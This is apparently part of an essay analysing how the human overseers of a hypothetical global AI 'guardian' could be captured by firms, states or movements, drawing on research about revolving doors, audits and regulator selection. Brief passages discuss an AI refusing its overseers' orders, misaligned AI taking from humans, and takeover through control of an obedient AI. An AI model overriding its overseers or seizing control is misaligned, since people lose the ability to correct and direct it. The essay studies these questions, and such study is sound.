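The most common public accusation, which is different from the one that worried the experts, is that large AI companies welcome safety rules because small competitors cannot afford to comply. In the former congressional staffer's version, a large company asks the government to make its existing practices compulsory. The company then has little more to spend, while its competitors have to catch up.

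The arithmetic behind this argument is sound. If a compulsory audit costs every company $5 million, it takes 0.05% of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 25% from one that earns $20 million. Desai also warns that audits could become too expensive for smaller developers. For now the accord excludes nobody, because it binds only its six signatories, and only morally. That could change if Congress turned it into law, since the six would already have compliance teams and might have shaped the standards. A law could avoid much of the problem by exempting small developers or those whose models pose little risk, but too broad an exemption would weaken the rule. Some companies tried to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models in this way.

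Two of Wei and colleagues' experts doubted in 2024 that companies were pursuing this strategy. One said that AI developers had not yet succeeded commercially and so had little market position to protect, which is much less true now. The other said that the strategy "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps small companies out. This argument is stronger for the most advanced models than for adapted versions of existing models, which many smaller companies make.

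People also use accusations of capture as a lobbying tool. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of the companies and investors who make them, since the accusers would often benefit from fewer rules. They cite Adler's study of Boston, which describes how talk of regulatory capture helped legitimise the deregulation of the city's ride-for-hire industry. The accusation that regulators served the taxi companies helped those companies' new competitors. A self-interested accuser may still be right, as the truckers who complained about the Interstate Commerce Commission probably were.

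Some critics accuse the movement that worries about catastrophic AI of capture, saying that its donors and researchers have made officials neglect more ordinary harms. The two-part test for capture applies to movements as well as firms. Wei and colleagues' interviews cannot settle whether these critics are right, because the study examined only the influence of companies.

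## How far the theory applies to a guardian's overseers

Today's AI officials mostly test and advise. A guardian's overseers could shut down a laboratory anywhere in the world, and nobody has ever held such a post. Any test of the four premises behind the fear of capture must therefore combine evidence about ordinary officials with inference about a guardian.

### What the guardian's help is worth

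An ordinary agency usually deals with one industry or a few related ones. A guardian would have no industry of its own, because almost any powerful technology might become a threat. Those with the most to gain would probably include:

- AI developers, who would want the overseers to clear their models and ban their competitors';
- states, which would want to keep their own weapons while the guardian disarmed their rivals;
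- weapons and biotechnology firms, which would want exemptions;
- political and religious movements, which might want the guardian to stop research they consider wrong, such as the genetic modification of embryos.

Full control of a guardian would be worth more than any past regulatory favour. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that people who directed a sufficiently powerful and obedient AI could take control of humanity, covertly or by manipulating populations into accepting them as leaders. But captured overseers would grant one ruling at a time, and a single ruling may be worth no more than an ordinary favour. By Stigler's figures, the American oil import quotas were worth about $2.5 billion a year to the industry, so five years of quotas would match the $12 billion pathogen exemption even before adjusting for inflation. The guardian's overseers would differ from earlier regulators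 mainly because they could grant more such favours, to more kinds of group.

States already seem to pay for influence over the United Nations Security Council, a much weaker global body. Ten of its 15 seats rotate among countries that serve two-year terms. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that a developing country received 59% more American aid, and 8% more UN development aid, while it held one of these seats. By one measure of voting power, each rotating member has less than 0.2% of the total, compared with 19.6% for each permanent member.

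Kuziemko and Werker think vote buying is a more likely explanation for the extra aid than a Security Council seat drawing attention to a poor country's needs, or a country's rising influence bringing it both a seat and more aid. Aid jumped in the year a country was elected, fell back almost as soon as its term ended, and was highest in years of major diplomatic events. However, they measured aid, not votes, so the study is better evidence that the United States tried to buy influence than that it succeeded.

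The theory's premise that some groups have a great deal at stake holds for a guardian, probably more strongly than for any existing agency. A wider mandate would raise the stakes further. Goertzel's AI Nanny, for example, was meant to help end scarcity as well as block dangerous technology, so anyone directing it would also have had influence over housing and computers.

### Decisions nobody notices

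Billions of people would take an interest in a guardian, but research on decisions that attract less attention suggests that this would solve only part of the problem of a disorganised public. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can cause layoffs, but the public rarely pays attention to the rules and political parties mostly leave them alone, so managers get to shape them. Culpepper attributes their influence to their lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference, not to campaign donations.

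In the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper sums up the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience means how much the public cares about an issue. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, gives the example of a Dutch committee on takeovers that managers dominated. The committee's results suited the managers, who wanted above all to keep their companies' takeover defences, though an outsider might have thought it had failed.

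*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) points out that the public can follow only a few issues at once. Press coverage is the weaker side's best hope, but it works less well when people no longer see the same news. Companies can also win in public, as when Swiss business associations helped turn voters against an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. Quiet deals can benefit groups other than business, and powerful Danish trade unions have used them too.

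An order to disarm a country would be front-page news everywhere, but a new definition of "contained" in an annex to the pathogen exemption would not. Suppose the overseers make 2,000 rulings a year. The press covers 20, each worth $50 billion to the groups involved, and ignores the other 1,980, each worth $1 billion. The rulings it ignores are worth $1.98 trillion in total, about twice the $1 trillion total for the rulings it covers.

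Small rulings by a guardian's overseers might still get more scrutiny than takeover rules do. If one person in a million followed them closely, those 8,000 people would probably be enough to read all 2,000 rulings, though they could read only what the overseers published.

A company seeking a favour may need to avoid voters' notice, but a powerful state may be willing to pay more for a vote that everyone is watching. American aid to Security Council members, for example, rose most when the UN was prominent in the news, because their votes mattered most then.

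The premise that interest groups organise better than the public probably holds for small technical rulings, where public opposition (w in the toy version of Peltzman's model) is close to zero. It is much weaker for dramatic decisions, at least when a company is seeking them.

### Swaying a handful of people

Suppose nine overseers decide by majority vote, so the twelve firms need five votes. If each overseer wants a favour worth $10 million, and the firms spend $4 to deliver each dollar of value, five votes cost $200 million, less than 2% of what the exemption is worth. At the same price per vote, a majority of the 435 members of the US House of Representatives would cost $8.7 billion.

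A small body is also safer to approach with an offer. If each official has a 20% chance of reporting it, there is a 33% chance that none of the five will. Among 218 members of the House, somebody would almost certainly report it. But journalists could watch nine people far more closely than a whole legislature, and the public could afford to pay them very well.

States have some means of influence that firms lack. Kuziemko and Werker mention that the United States cut aid to Yemen after Yemen refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. States can also hide their favours. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* argues that the United States gives aid directly when Americans approve of the recipient country, and works through bodies such as the International Monetary Fund when they are more sceptical. If governments appointed the overseers, a state could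 reward or punish those governments without speaking to an overseer.

Money might matter less if a guardian ended scarcity, because an overseer with plenty of everything would have less use for a well-paid job. The firms might also care less about $12 billion. But abundance could not make every scientist the most admired in the field or give every religion the final say on what research to allow.

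Status and belief would replace money as the main means of influence, but this is a guess, because no official has ever worked amid such abundance. The guess is plausible because Kwak's work on bank regulators and Culpepper's on legislators both describe officials who deferred to people they respected without being paid to. Abundance would also do little to weaken a state's wish to disarm its rival or a movement's wish to stop research it considers sinful.

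The premise that groups have ways to sway overseers therefore looks sound. Strict rules on payments would help but would miss much of the influence.

### Correcting a captured guardian

In most well-known cases of alleged capture, something outside the agency exposed the problem or limited the damage. Most of these outside checks would be weaker if a single guardian covered the whole world.

| Check | How it worked for an ordinary agency | Under a single guardian |
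|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Cheap fares within California and Texas showed what the Civil Aeronautics Board was costing passengers | There is no second guardian to compare it with |
| Rival regulators | China grounded the 737 MAX before the American regulator did | No other regulator has similar knowledge or power |
| Courts | The Supreme Court ruled against the Interstate Commerce Commission more often as its decisions got worse | Courts may need the guardian's help to enforce a ruling |
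| Exit | People and firms can move to another country | The guardian's rules apply everywhere |
| Disaster | The Fukushima meltdowns led to a parliamentary inquiry | The guardian prevents most disasters |

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models the value of exit when a misaligned AI can either trade with humans or rob them, so applying it to human overseers is an inference. If people can move to a rival AI, an AI that takes too much loses future income. If they can't leave, a sufficiently patient AI still takes only part of what they produce, because it has an "encompassing interest" in their continued work.

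Captured overseers would have little of this interest. Suppose an overseer granted an unsafe exemption in return for a favour worth $10 million, and the exemption cost the world $80 billion. If that loss were shared equally among everyone in the world, the overseer's share would be $10. Overseers could also die in a pandemic, which gives them a much stronger reason for restraint, but that reason applies only to the gravest dangers.

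Other governments would have more power over an AI company than over a guardian. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies open to investors worldwide should develop human-level AI. Foreign governments could buy voting shares in such a company, regulate its products in their own countries and, as a last resort, seize its data centres there. A guardian that controlled robots worldwide could presumably defend its data centres, which would leave those governments with little except diplomacy.

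Even the legislature of the country that built the guardian might know too little to object. Bostrom notes that only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Vice President Harry Truman did not know about it until President Roosevelt died.

A successful guardian might also lose the public's attention. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century before a vaccination campaign eradicated it (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). By 2019, the World Health Organization (WHO) was under pressure to reduce or stop its work on smallpox and related viruses, which most people no longer considered a threat. The head of WHO's emergencies programme described this pressure to its board after outbreaks of mpox, a related disease, had shown that the danger was real (WHO, 2024, *Provisional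 summary record of the eleventh meeting*).

Preventing disasters would also remove the events that most often expose capture. A captured agency with a 30% chance of disaster in each decade has an 83% chance of at least one within 50 years. If a guardian prevented 99% of these disasters, the chance would fall to 1.5%. This would be mostly good, since it would spare the public the disasters. But the guardian might not catch a leak from a laboratory that its overseers had told it not to inspect, and quieter harms, such as high prices and blocked research, could continue for decades.

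An expiry date might not end the arrangement either. Goertzel suggested that people could launch the Nanny again if they had not solved the hard problems when its 200 years were up.

The premise about correction is the most worrying of the four for a guardian. It is also the one founders could do the most to change, by giving courts or a second official body real power over the guardian.

### Could the guardian police its overseers?

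A guardian with access to worldwide surveillance could probably detect most bribes, and firms that knew this might not offer any. But the overseers would decide whether it watched them, and they would receive its findings. If five of the nine had made side deals, they could order it to stop looking and to search for embarrassing facts about the other four. A guardian that always watched its overseers and reported to someone else would deter bribery. It would be less useful against a job offer that nobody mentions until an overseer has left office, and it could hardly stop an overseer from admiring the firms' scientists.

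The guardian might instead refuse orders that result from capture. It would then have to judge its own overseers, and it would sometimes be wrong. Suppose the overseers give 1,000 orders, of which 20 are captured. A guardian that recognised 95% of the captured orders and wrongly suspected 2% of the honest ones would refuse 19 captured orders and about 20 honest ones.

A superintelligence might make far fewer factual mistakes, but not every disagreement about the public interest is factual. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts and found 14 goals for regulating AI. A guardian that chose among such goals would be governing, and its overseers would be little more than advisers. The guardian could avoid most of this problem by refusing only a short list of orders, such as orders to lie, but then it would not refuse a request to renew an exemption.

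Goertzel's design includes an inhibition against anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. This safeguard does not require the machine to recognise corruption, and it would probably block an order to release a virus or install a dictator. It would do much less to stop obscure rulings on which most people have no opinion.

Governments can be equally silent, even about smallpox. The last known stocks of the virus are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 1998 WHO asked its 191 member states whether to destroy them. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) reports that 74 were in favour, one was against and four were undecided. The other 112 did not respond. Supporters of destruction made up 94% of the states that answered but only 39% of the membership.

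Goertzel's rule concerns what people would think if they knew about an action, so the guardian could not assume that people who say nothing have no objection. It would have to decide how much information to imagine giving them. Suppose a one-line description of the pathogen exemption would leave 5% of people opposed and most of the rest indifferent, while an hour's briefing on the danger and the profits would leave 70% opposed. The guardian would grant the exemption if it imagined giving the description, and might refuse it if it imagined giving the briefing. An obedient guardian would presumably let its overseers choose which to use.

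### An exemption that keeps growing

The rule also applies to only one action at a time, so a long series of small changes might never trigger it. Suppose the overseers renew the pathogen exemption every five years, each term carries a new risk of an accident, and any accident costs the world $80 billion.

| Year | What the firms ask for | Their reason | Gain to the firms | Chance of an accident | Expected cost to the public |
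|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Work in 12 laboratories | New vaccines | $12 billion | 10% | $8 billion |
| 5 | Three more laboratories | Demand for the vaccines | $15 billion | 12.5% | $10 billion |
| 10 | Fewer inspections | Ten years without an accident | $16 billion | 15% | $12 billion |
| 15 | More contagious pathogens | A new virus has appeared in nature | $18 billion | 20% | $16 billion |
| 20 | Secret results | Terrorists might copy the work | $19 billion | 25% | $20 billion |

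Each request comes with a respectable reason. In dollars, the three extra laboratories are worthwhile, because they add $3 billion in gains and $2 billion in expected costs. Reducing inspections is not, because it saves the firms $1 billion but adds $2 billion to the public's expected costs. The exemption as a whole still produces $16 billion in gains and $12 billion in costs, so overseers who ask only whether it is worth renewing will approve the change. The same thing happens in year 15.

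In year 20 even the exemption as a whole costs more than it gains. The firms can hide this with a small error. If their experts put the chance of an accident at 22% instead of 25%, the expected cost falls to $17.6 billion and the renewal looks worthwhile. The guardian could correct the estimate only if the overseers asked, and outside scientists will find it harder to correct once the results are secret.

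The firms' safety record is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if every figure in the table is right, there is a 79% chance of no accident in the first ten years and a 54% chance of none in the first twenty.

Nobody in this example takes a bribe. The overseers who approve the last renewal may never have met those who granted the first, and they compare each request with the exemption they inherited. If the firms had asked for the final terms at the start, the overseers would have refused after simply weighing the gains against the losses. From year 10, the pattern could meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture if the firms deliberately pursued their own advantage and their efforts helped win the renewals.

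The remaining stocks of smallpox virus show how long a temporary permission can last. WHO's expert advisers proposed destroying them by the end of 1993, and later by June 1995. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, recommended June 1999, subject to a further decision. As that date approached, the Assembly allowed "temporary retention" for research until 2002 at the latest (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2001). The research was still unfinished in 2002, so the Assembly authorised "further, temporary, retention" and set no new date (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2002).

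The reasons for keeping the virus then changed. Asher reports that a 2010 review for WHO found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. The Assembly nevertheless put off the decision in 2011, after four earlier postponements, according to CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction*. By 2016 advances in synthetic biology had made it possible to recreate the virus from public information, and the Assembly asked its advisers to look again at what research was needed. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) states that most of the advisers thought live virus was no longer needed to develop vaccines but was still needed to develop antiviral drugs. In 2024 the United States and Russia were still arguing for more research, while Thailand wanted the stocks destroyed. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list visits to both laboratories between November 2025 and May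 2026, and WHO still calls the retention temporary.

None of this proves capture. The two countries that hold the virus clearly wanted to keep it, but they argued their case openly, and 27 other countries co-sponsored the American proposal in 2011. The research also had a serious purpose, and in 2018 American regulators approved the first drug for treating smallpox.

The permission has outlasted four proposed deadlines, but its conditions have not loosened as the conditions on the twelve firms did. In 1999 WHO's advisers recommended inspecting the laboratories at least every five years if the Assembly delayed destruction again. By 2019 the inspectors were visiting every two years.

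## Rules for the overseers as individuals

The twelve firms' exemption kept growing because successive overseers agreed to each new request. The most familiar safeguards against this are rules for the officials themselves, covering where they may work after leaving office, what they earn, how long they serve and how they are appointed. Governments have tried all of these on ordinary officials, with mixed results.

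### Cooling-off periods and employment bans

A cooling-off period is usually narrower than a ban on taking certain jobs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012), American federal law mostly stops former officials from lobbying current ones for a private employer. Only narrow rules for bank examiners and procurement officials go further. A senior lawyer can leave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a firm that defends clients against it and immediately advise those clients behind the scenes, but cannot contact the SEC on their behalf for the first year.

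Such a rule does most to reduce the value of connections. Companies that hired former American officials won more contracts only if the official had left government within the past two years, so a two-year wait would remove much of the benefit. It does less to stop a firm from rewarding silence, because the firm can pay later. An overseer who values a dollar a year from now at 90 cents today would accept about $12.3 million after two years instead of $10 million immediately. The extra $2.3 million is small compared with the $12 billion at stake for the twelve firms.

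*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of cooling-off laws on US state legislators. Forty states had passed such laws at different times, so the study could compare states with and without them. The laws more than halved the share of departing legislators who registered as lobbyists within two years, from a baseline of 9.4%.

But the laws also changed who ran for office. About 15% fewer new candidates came forward, sitting legislators were more likely to seek another term, and the share of candidates with no opponent rose by 9.4 percentage points from 31%. Entry fell most among independents and moderates. Fisman and colleagues explain that losing a later lobbying job matters less to people with strong ideological views, who want office anyway. A strict ban on overseers taking industry jobs later could have the same effect.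 It might deter a moderate virologist but not someone who thinks all pathogen research is immoral, which would make the guardian easier for an ideological movement to capture even as it reduced the influence of firms.

Officials can also sidestep a ban, as American federal staff do when they keep their pay below the threshold that triggers the one-year rule ($172,400 in 2021). Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used 22 million yearly payroll records and found unusual clusters of salaries just below the threshold in 33 of 166 agencies. These staff gave up as much as $6,400 a year to stay below it, and were later more likely than their colleagues to leave government and become lobbyists. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found that congressional staff did much the same after a 2007 law set a similar threshold for them.

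The SEC is a useful test because its staff were exempt from the rule until 2014. Salaries began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers just above the threshold also became more active in enforcement relative to those just below it. This suggests that a ban can make officials stricter if it really limits their options. But by then 94% of the lawyers near the threshold were below it, up from 64%, and the few who stayed above it may have had no plans to leave.

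A guardian's founders could close this loophole by attaching the ban to the post instead of the salary. A longer ban might achieve little. In a model that Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted to their data, doubling the ban to two years reduced leniency by only 0.5%, partly because more staff avoided it. In the same model, doubling the personal downside of leniency through closer monitoring reduced leniency by 50% and the supply of recruits by 4%. The 50% figure follows almost directly from the equations the researchers chose, so it is weak evidence about how much monitoring would achieve in practice. A more reliable conclusion is that officials can avoid a salary threshold more easily than close monitoring.

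It is harder to tell whether the public benefits from such bans. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) examined electricity prices in American states from 1960 to 1996. Most revolving-door laws covered state employees in general, so states had probably not passed them in response to electricity prices. Industrial customers paid roughly 5% to 9% less in the first four years after a law took effect, but the difference then disappeared. Households and other businesses saw no clear change. The true effect may have been smaller, because industrial prices were already about 3% to 4% lower just before the laws, although that gap could have been chance.

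Law and Long suggest that regulators eventually had to let utilities pass on rising costs, and that the utilities may have found other ways to influence the regulators. Large industrial customers could also have gained influence when the utilities lost it. If so, a rule aimed at one interest group helped another, but only temporarily.

Evidence from municipal bonds is just as ambiguous. After some states restricted the jobs that officials who issue these bonds could take on leaving government, the bonds became simpler, which suggests that the banks selling them had less influence. But Brancaccio and Kang (2025) caution that simpler bonds may not be better for the government, because complicated ones allow more flexible repayment.

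### Pay and pensions

Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that paying officials well deters bribery, provided somebody is watching, because well-paid officials have more to lose if caught. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

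A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an overseer who accepts a favour worth F has a chance d of discovery, and discovery costs the overseer both the favour and a pension worth V. Honesty pays if

V ≥ F × (1 − d) / d

If the twelve firms spent all $12 billion on five of the nine overseers, and each dollar delivered cost the firms $4, each of the five would receive $600 million.

| Chance of discovery | Pension needed against a $10 million favour | Pension needed against a $600 million favour |
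|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 million | $5.4 billion |
| 50% | $10 million | $600 million |
| 90% | $1.1 million | $67 million |

A generous pension would deter overseers from accepting modest favours. Unless discovery was very likely, it would not deter them from accepting larger offers from firms willing to spend most of what they stood to gain. The pension would have to depend on honest conduct and not on reappointment, because otherwise the governments that appoint overseers could use it to control them.

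The pension could also make a lifetime employment ban bearable. Almost any large company might want something from a guardian, so a ban on working for affected groups would rule out most private jobs. If each of the nine overseers gave up $5 million a year for 20 years, replacing that income would cost $900 million, much less than the value of one pathogen exemption. Replacing $300,000 a year for each of 3,000 specialist staff over the same period would cost $18 billion.

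Money would not fully replace a career, either. A 40-year-old scientist might refuse a post that meant never working in a laboratory again, while someone close to retirement would accept it. The people a ban deters may also be unusually capable. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that staff who kept their pay below the threshold had received nearly 30% more promotions than comparable colleagues. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang report in *Navigating the Revolving Door* (2025) that senior regulators who move between government and industry manage more complex regulations than those who do not. A narrower ban that let former overseers teach or work in public hospitals would lose fewer recruits.

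### Rotation and short terms

Replacing the overseers often would force the firms to win the trust of each new group, though a reputation for rewarding earlier overseers might be enough to win it. Elected members of the United Nations Security Council serve two-year terms, yet the United States seems to have paid for influence over them.

Short terms also produce more former overseers. Over 30 years, nine seats would produce 18 departures with 15-year terms and 90 with three-year terms. Each of the 90 would know something about the guardian that firms would pay for, and most would need another job. Lifetime pensions for all 90 would cost five times as much as for the 18.

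Restricting overseers' later work can also leave them with less knowledge of the job. In Law and Long's sample of 97 departing utility commissioners, the average time in office was 6.6 years, but commissioners legally barred from working on their old cases had served about three years less than the others. Each extra year in office may have ruled out more future work. A companion study, *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011), found that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws also had less expertise. Inexperienced overseers would depend more on their permanent staff and on the firms' lawyers, who would not rotate.

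The McCombs School of Business describes a favouritism towards former employers that fades with time, so a three-year term might also cover only an overseer's most biased years. One remedy is a waiting period at the start of the job. In the school's *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, one of the researchers argues for keeping SEC staff away from their former employers' filings for longer than a year, but a colleague points out that this would be hard with so few staff. It would be harder still with nine overseers, since several might have worked for the same firms.

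A long term without reappointment seems better for a guardian. An overseer with 12 or 15 years in office could learn the work, would not need to please anyone to stay, and could retire afterwards. But a badly chosen overseer would also stay in office that long.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to keep inspectors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, a court required highly polluting factories to hire and pay a private auditor to visit three times a year and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the court required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and made false reports grounds for losing their licence.

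These safeguards did not work. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Rotation could not solve the problem, because the factory would also choose and pay the next auditor. The AI companies that signed the White House accord will hire their auditors on much the same terms.

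Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

- *Assignment.* Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- *Payment.* Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- *Back-checks.* Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
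- *Bonuses.* In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of the factories met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

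Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and not from finding more honest people.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water, with no clear change in air pollution. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the measured difference, and limiting their influence reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

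The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For example, a higher fee without back-checks might only increase a dishonest auditor's income.

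J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015. Two studies of government audits also suggest that inspectors do better when the inspected body does not control them. Vannutelli's *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* found that municipal finances improved after a reform had auditors assigned at random instead of chosen by local politicians. *Audit Centralization and Audit Quality* reports that auditors detected over 50% more suspicious spending when six Chinese provinces took control of the budgets and staffing of city audits in 2016. Detection also improved in cities that kept their existing auditors.

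For a guardian, founders could appoint 45 overseers and draw nine at random for each ruling. If the firms had won over five overseers, the chance of all five sitting on a given panel would be about 1 in 9,700. The firms would need 23 for a better than even chance of a majority on the panel. At $40 million each, 23 overseers would cost $920 million, compared with $200 million for five. The firms could still afford that, but if each overseer had a 20% chance of reporting an offer, the chance that all 23 would keep quiet would be 0.6%, compared with 33% for five.

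Back-checks would be more difficult than in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same chimney again and the regulator could punish factories for what the engineers found. To check an overseer's report on pathogen research, a reviewer would need to question the guardian independently, because a reviewer who only repeated the overseer's question would not notice if it was the wrong one.

### Election, appointment or lot

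How overseers are chosen determines whom they have to please. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), Besley and Coate argue that appointment lets interest groups take advantage of voters' limited attention. Few people choose a governor because of electricity prices, so a governor who appoints the utility regulator can favor the utilities without losing many votes. If voters elect the regulator separately, electricity is the main issue in that election, and candidates have a reason to side with consumers.

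Their data from American states support this, and Besley cites research that found lower telephone rates in states with elected commissioners. Law and Long repeated the electricity analysis with somewhat different data and methods, and found that households paid about 5% less under elected commissioners but businesses and industry paid no less. That would fit commissioners courting households, which have most of the votes. Lower prices are also not always better for the public, because they can leave too little money for maintenance.

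Elections also give firms a way to buy influence. In 2005, the repeal of a federal law let electric utilities contribute to campaigns in 30 states. *Easing Restrictions to Corporate Influence* (Van Orden, 2022) found that regulators in those states then allowed the utilities higher returns. The money could have influenced elected commissioners or the politicians who appoint commissioners in other states, so appointing commissioners would not necessarily prevent the problem.

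A worldwide election for overseers would be hard to run, and candidates would need a lot of money to reach 8 billion people. Voters might learn where the candidates stood on pandemics, but not on the definition of "contained" in an annex. Appointment by governments would be simpler and could select for expertise, but powerful states could pressure the governments making the appointments.

Choosing overseers by lot would avoid both campaigns and patrons. Some governments have asked randomly selected citizens for advice on policy. In 2004, an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia, Canada, recommended a new voting system. Almost 58% of voters supported it in a referendum, short of the required 60%. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising abortion law, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

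These assemblies show that ordinary people can study a complex issue and reach conclusions that many other citizens accept. They are weaker evidence about capture, because the members served briefly, had no power to decide, and did not face an industry with billions of dollars at stake. The draw can also go wrong. The Irish assembly dropped seven replacement members after it emerged that a recruiter had found them through personal contacts.

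Most people chosen by lot would know little about pathogens and would depend on whoever briefed them, quite possibly experts whom the twelve firms had trained or funded. These citizens therefore seem better suited to deciding one clearly defined question, such as whether to renew the exemption, after hearing from both sides. Directing the guardian every day would take experience they lack.

### Which channels remain open

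Some of these rules would work better together. A lifetime ban would make it hard to attract recruits without a pension, and the pension would deter bribes only if overseers were also monitored. Long terms would preserve expertise, and random assignment to cases would make it harder for firms to exploit the relationships that long terms allow. But rules about individuals would do little to stop a group that shapes what the whole field believes, because it wouldn't need any particular overseer's cooperation.

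| Rule | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Selling recent contacts and inside knowledge | Rewards paid later |
| Lifetime employment ban | Jobs as a reward for silence | Favours to relatives, and recruits who already support a movement |
| High pay and a pension that misconduct would forfeit | Modest bribes, if discovery is likely | Very large bribes, and sincere agreement with the firms |
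| Short terms | Trust built up over many years | Dependence on staff and firms for knowledge, and the need for another job |
| Random assignment with back-checks | Choosing a friendly overseer, and false reports | Beliefs that all the overseers share, and badly chosen questions |
| Election | Unpopular favours on well-known issues | Campaign money, and rulings nobody follows |
| Appointment | Direct campaign gifts to overseers | Pressure on the governments that appoint them |
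| Selection by lot | Winning over overseers in advance | Control of the draw, and one-sided briefings |

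## Designing the overseeing body to resist capture

Rules for individual overseers leave every decision with one body, so a group can still get what it wants by winning over most of that body's members. A guardian's founders could also divide the body, admit an opponent to its proceedings, or limit what it may decide.

### Several monitors instead of one

Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) showed that splitting tasks and information among several regulators can make capture harder, even if all of them are selfish. One explanation is that regulators who have only part of the information cannot tell how much their silence is worth to the firm. To be sure the firm will accept their price, they have to ask for little, so the public can outbid the firm cheaply. The result holds only if regulators make such cautious offers.

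A simpler arrangement gives several monitors the whole picture. Suppose six bodies can each question the guardian about the pathogen work, and the public promises a reward to whichever is first to publish proof of danger. The twelve firms have $12 billion at stake and spend $4 to deliver each dollar of value, so they can offer at most $3 billion. They have to divide it six ways, because a single report would ruin the deal. With N monitors, the reward must be at least

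Δ / [N(1 + λ)]

For six monitors this is $0.5 billion, a sixth of what a single body would need, and the public pays it only once.

Each monitor would also have to trust the other five to stay silent. If each has a 10% chance of reporting, the chance that all five stay silent is 59%. A promise of $0.5 billion that depends on their silence is worth about $0.3 billion, and the reward could fall to the same amount.

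More monitors also cost more to run. Suppose each monitor costs $10 million per ruling. The public pays the reward only if the work is unsafe, which has a 10% chance, and each dollar of tax does 30 cents of economic damage.

| Monitors | Reward needed | Expected damage from taxes | Running costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 billion | $90 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $1.5 billion | $45 million | $20 million | $65 million |
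| 3 | $1 billion | $30 million | $30 million | $60 million |
| 6 | $0.5 billion | $15 million | $60 million | $75 million |

Three monitors are cheapest on these figures, but the differences are tiny compared with the $68 billion the world would lose from a suppressed finding. Voters might also accept a $0.5 billion reward more readily than a $1 billion one.

All of this assumes that the monitors are independent. If one employer decides which questions all six may ask the guardian, the firms need to win over only that employer, and can spend the whole $3 billion on it. Protecting the monitors from dismissal would not help, because they would have no findings to report on questions they were never allowed to ask.

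A shared outlook is harder to fix, because rewarding monitors for reporting dangers does little if they don't see any. Suppose each of six monitors has a 30% chance of overlooking a danger. If their mistakes are independent, all six will overlook it about once in 1,400 cases. But if they all trained in the same field, there might be a 20% chance that none of them learned to recognise the danger. Each monitor could still have a 30% chance of overlooking it, but the chance that all six do would be about 20%. Adding a seventh monitor from the same field would make almost no difference.

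Adding monitors also produces more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly reports danger in 2% of safe cases, at least one of the six will do so in about 11% of them. A prize for being first encourages haste, so the public should pay only after someone has confirmed the finding.

Moss and Carpenter add that dividing a regulator can backfire in a complex field such as finance. McCarty's work suggests that the problem in such fields is sometimes a shortage of expertise, and spreading a few experts across several agencies could leave each agency more dependent on industry. A guardian would ease the shortage by explaining things to anyone allowed to ask, but the monitors would still need people who knew what to ask.

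### A third party at the table

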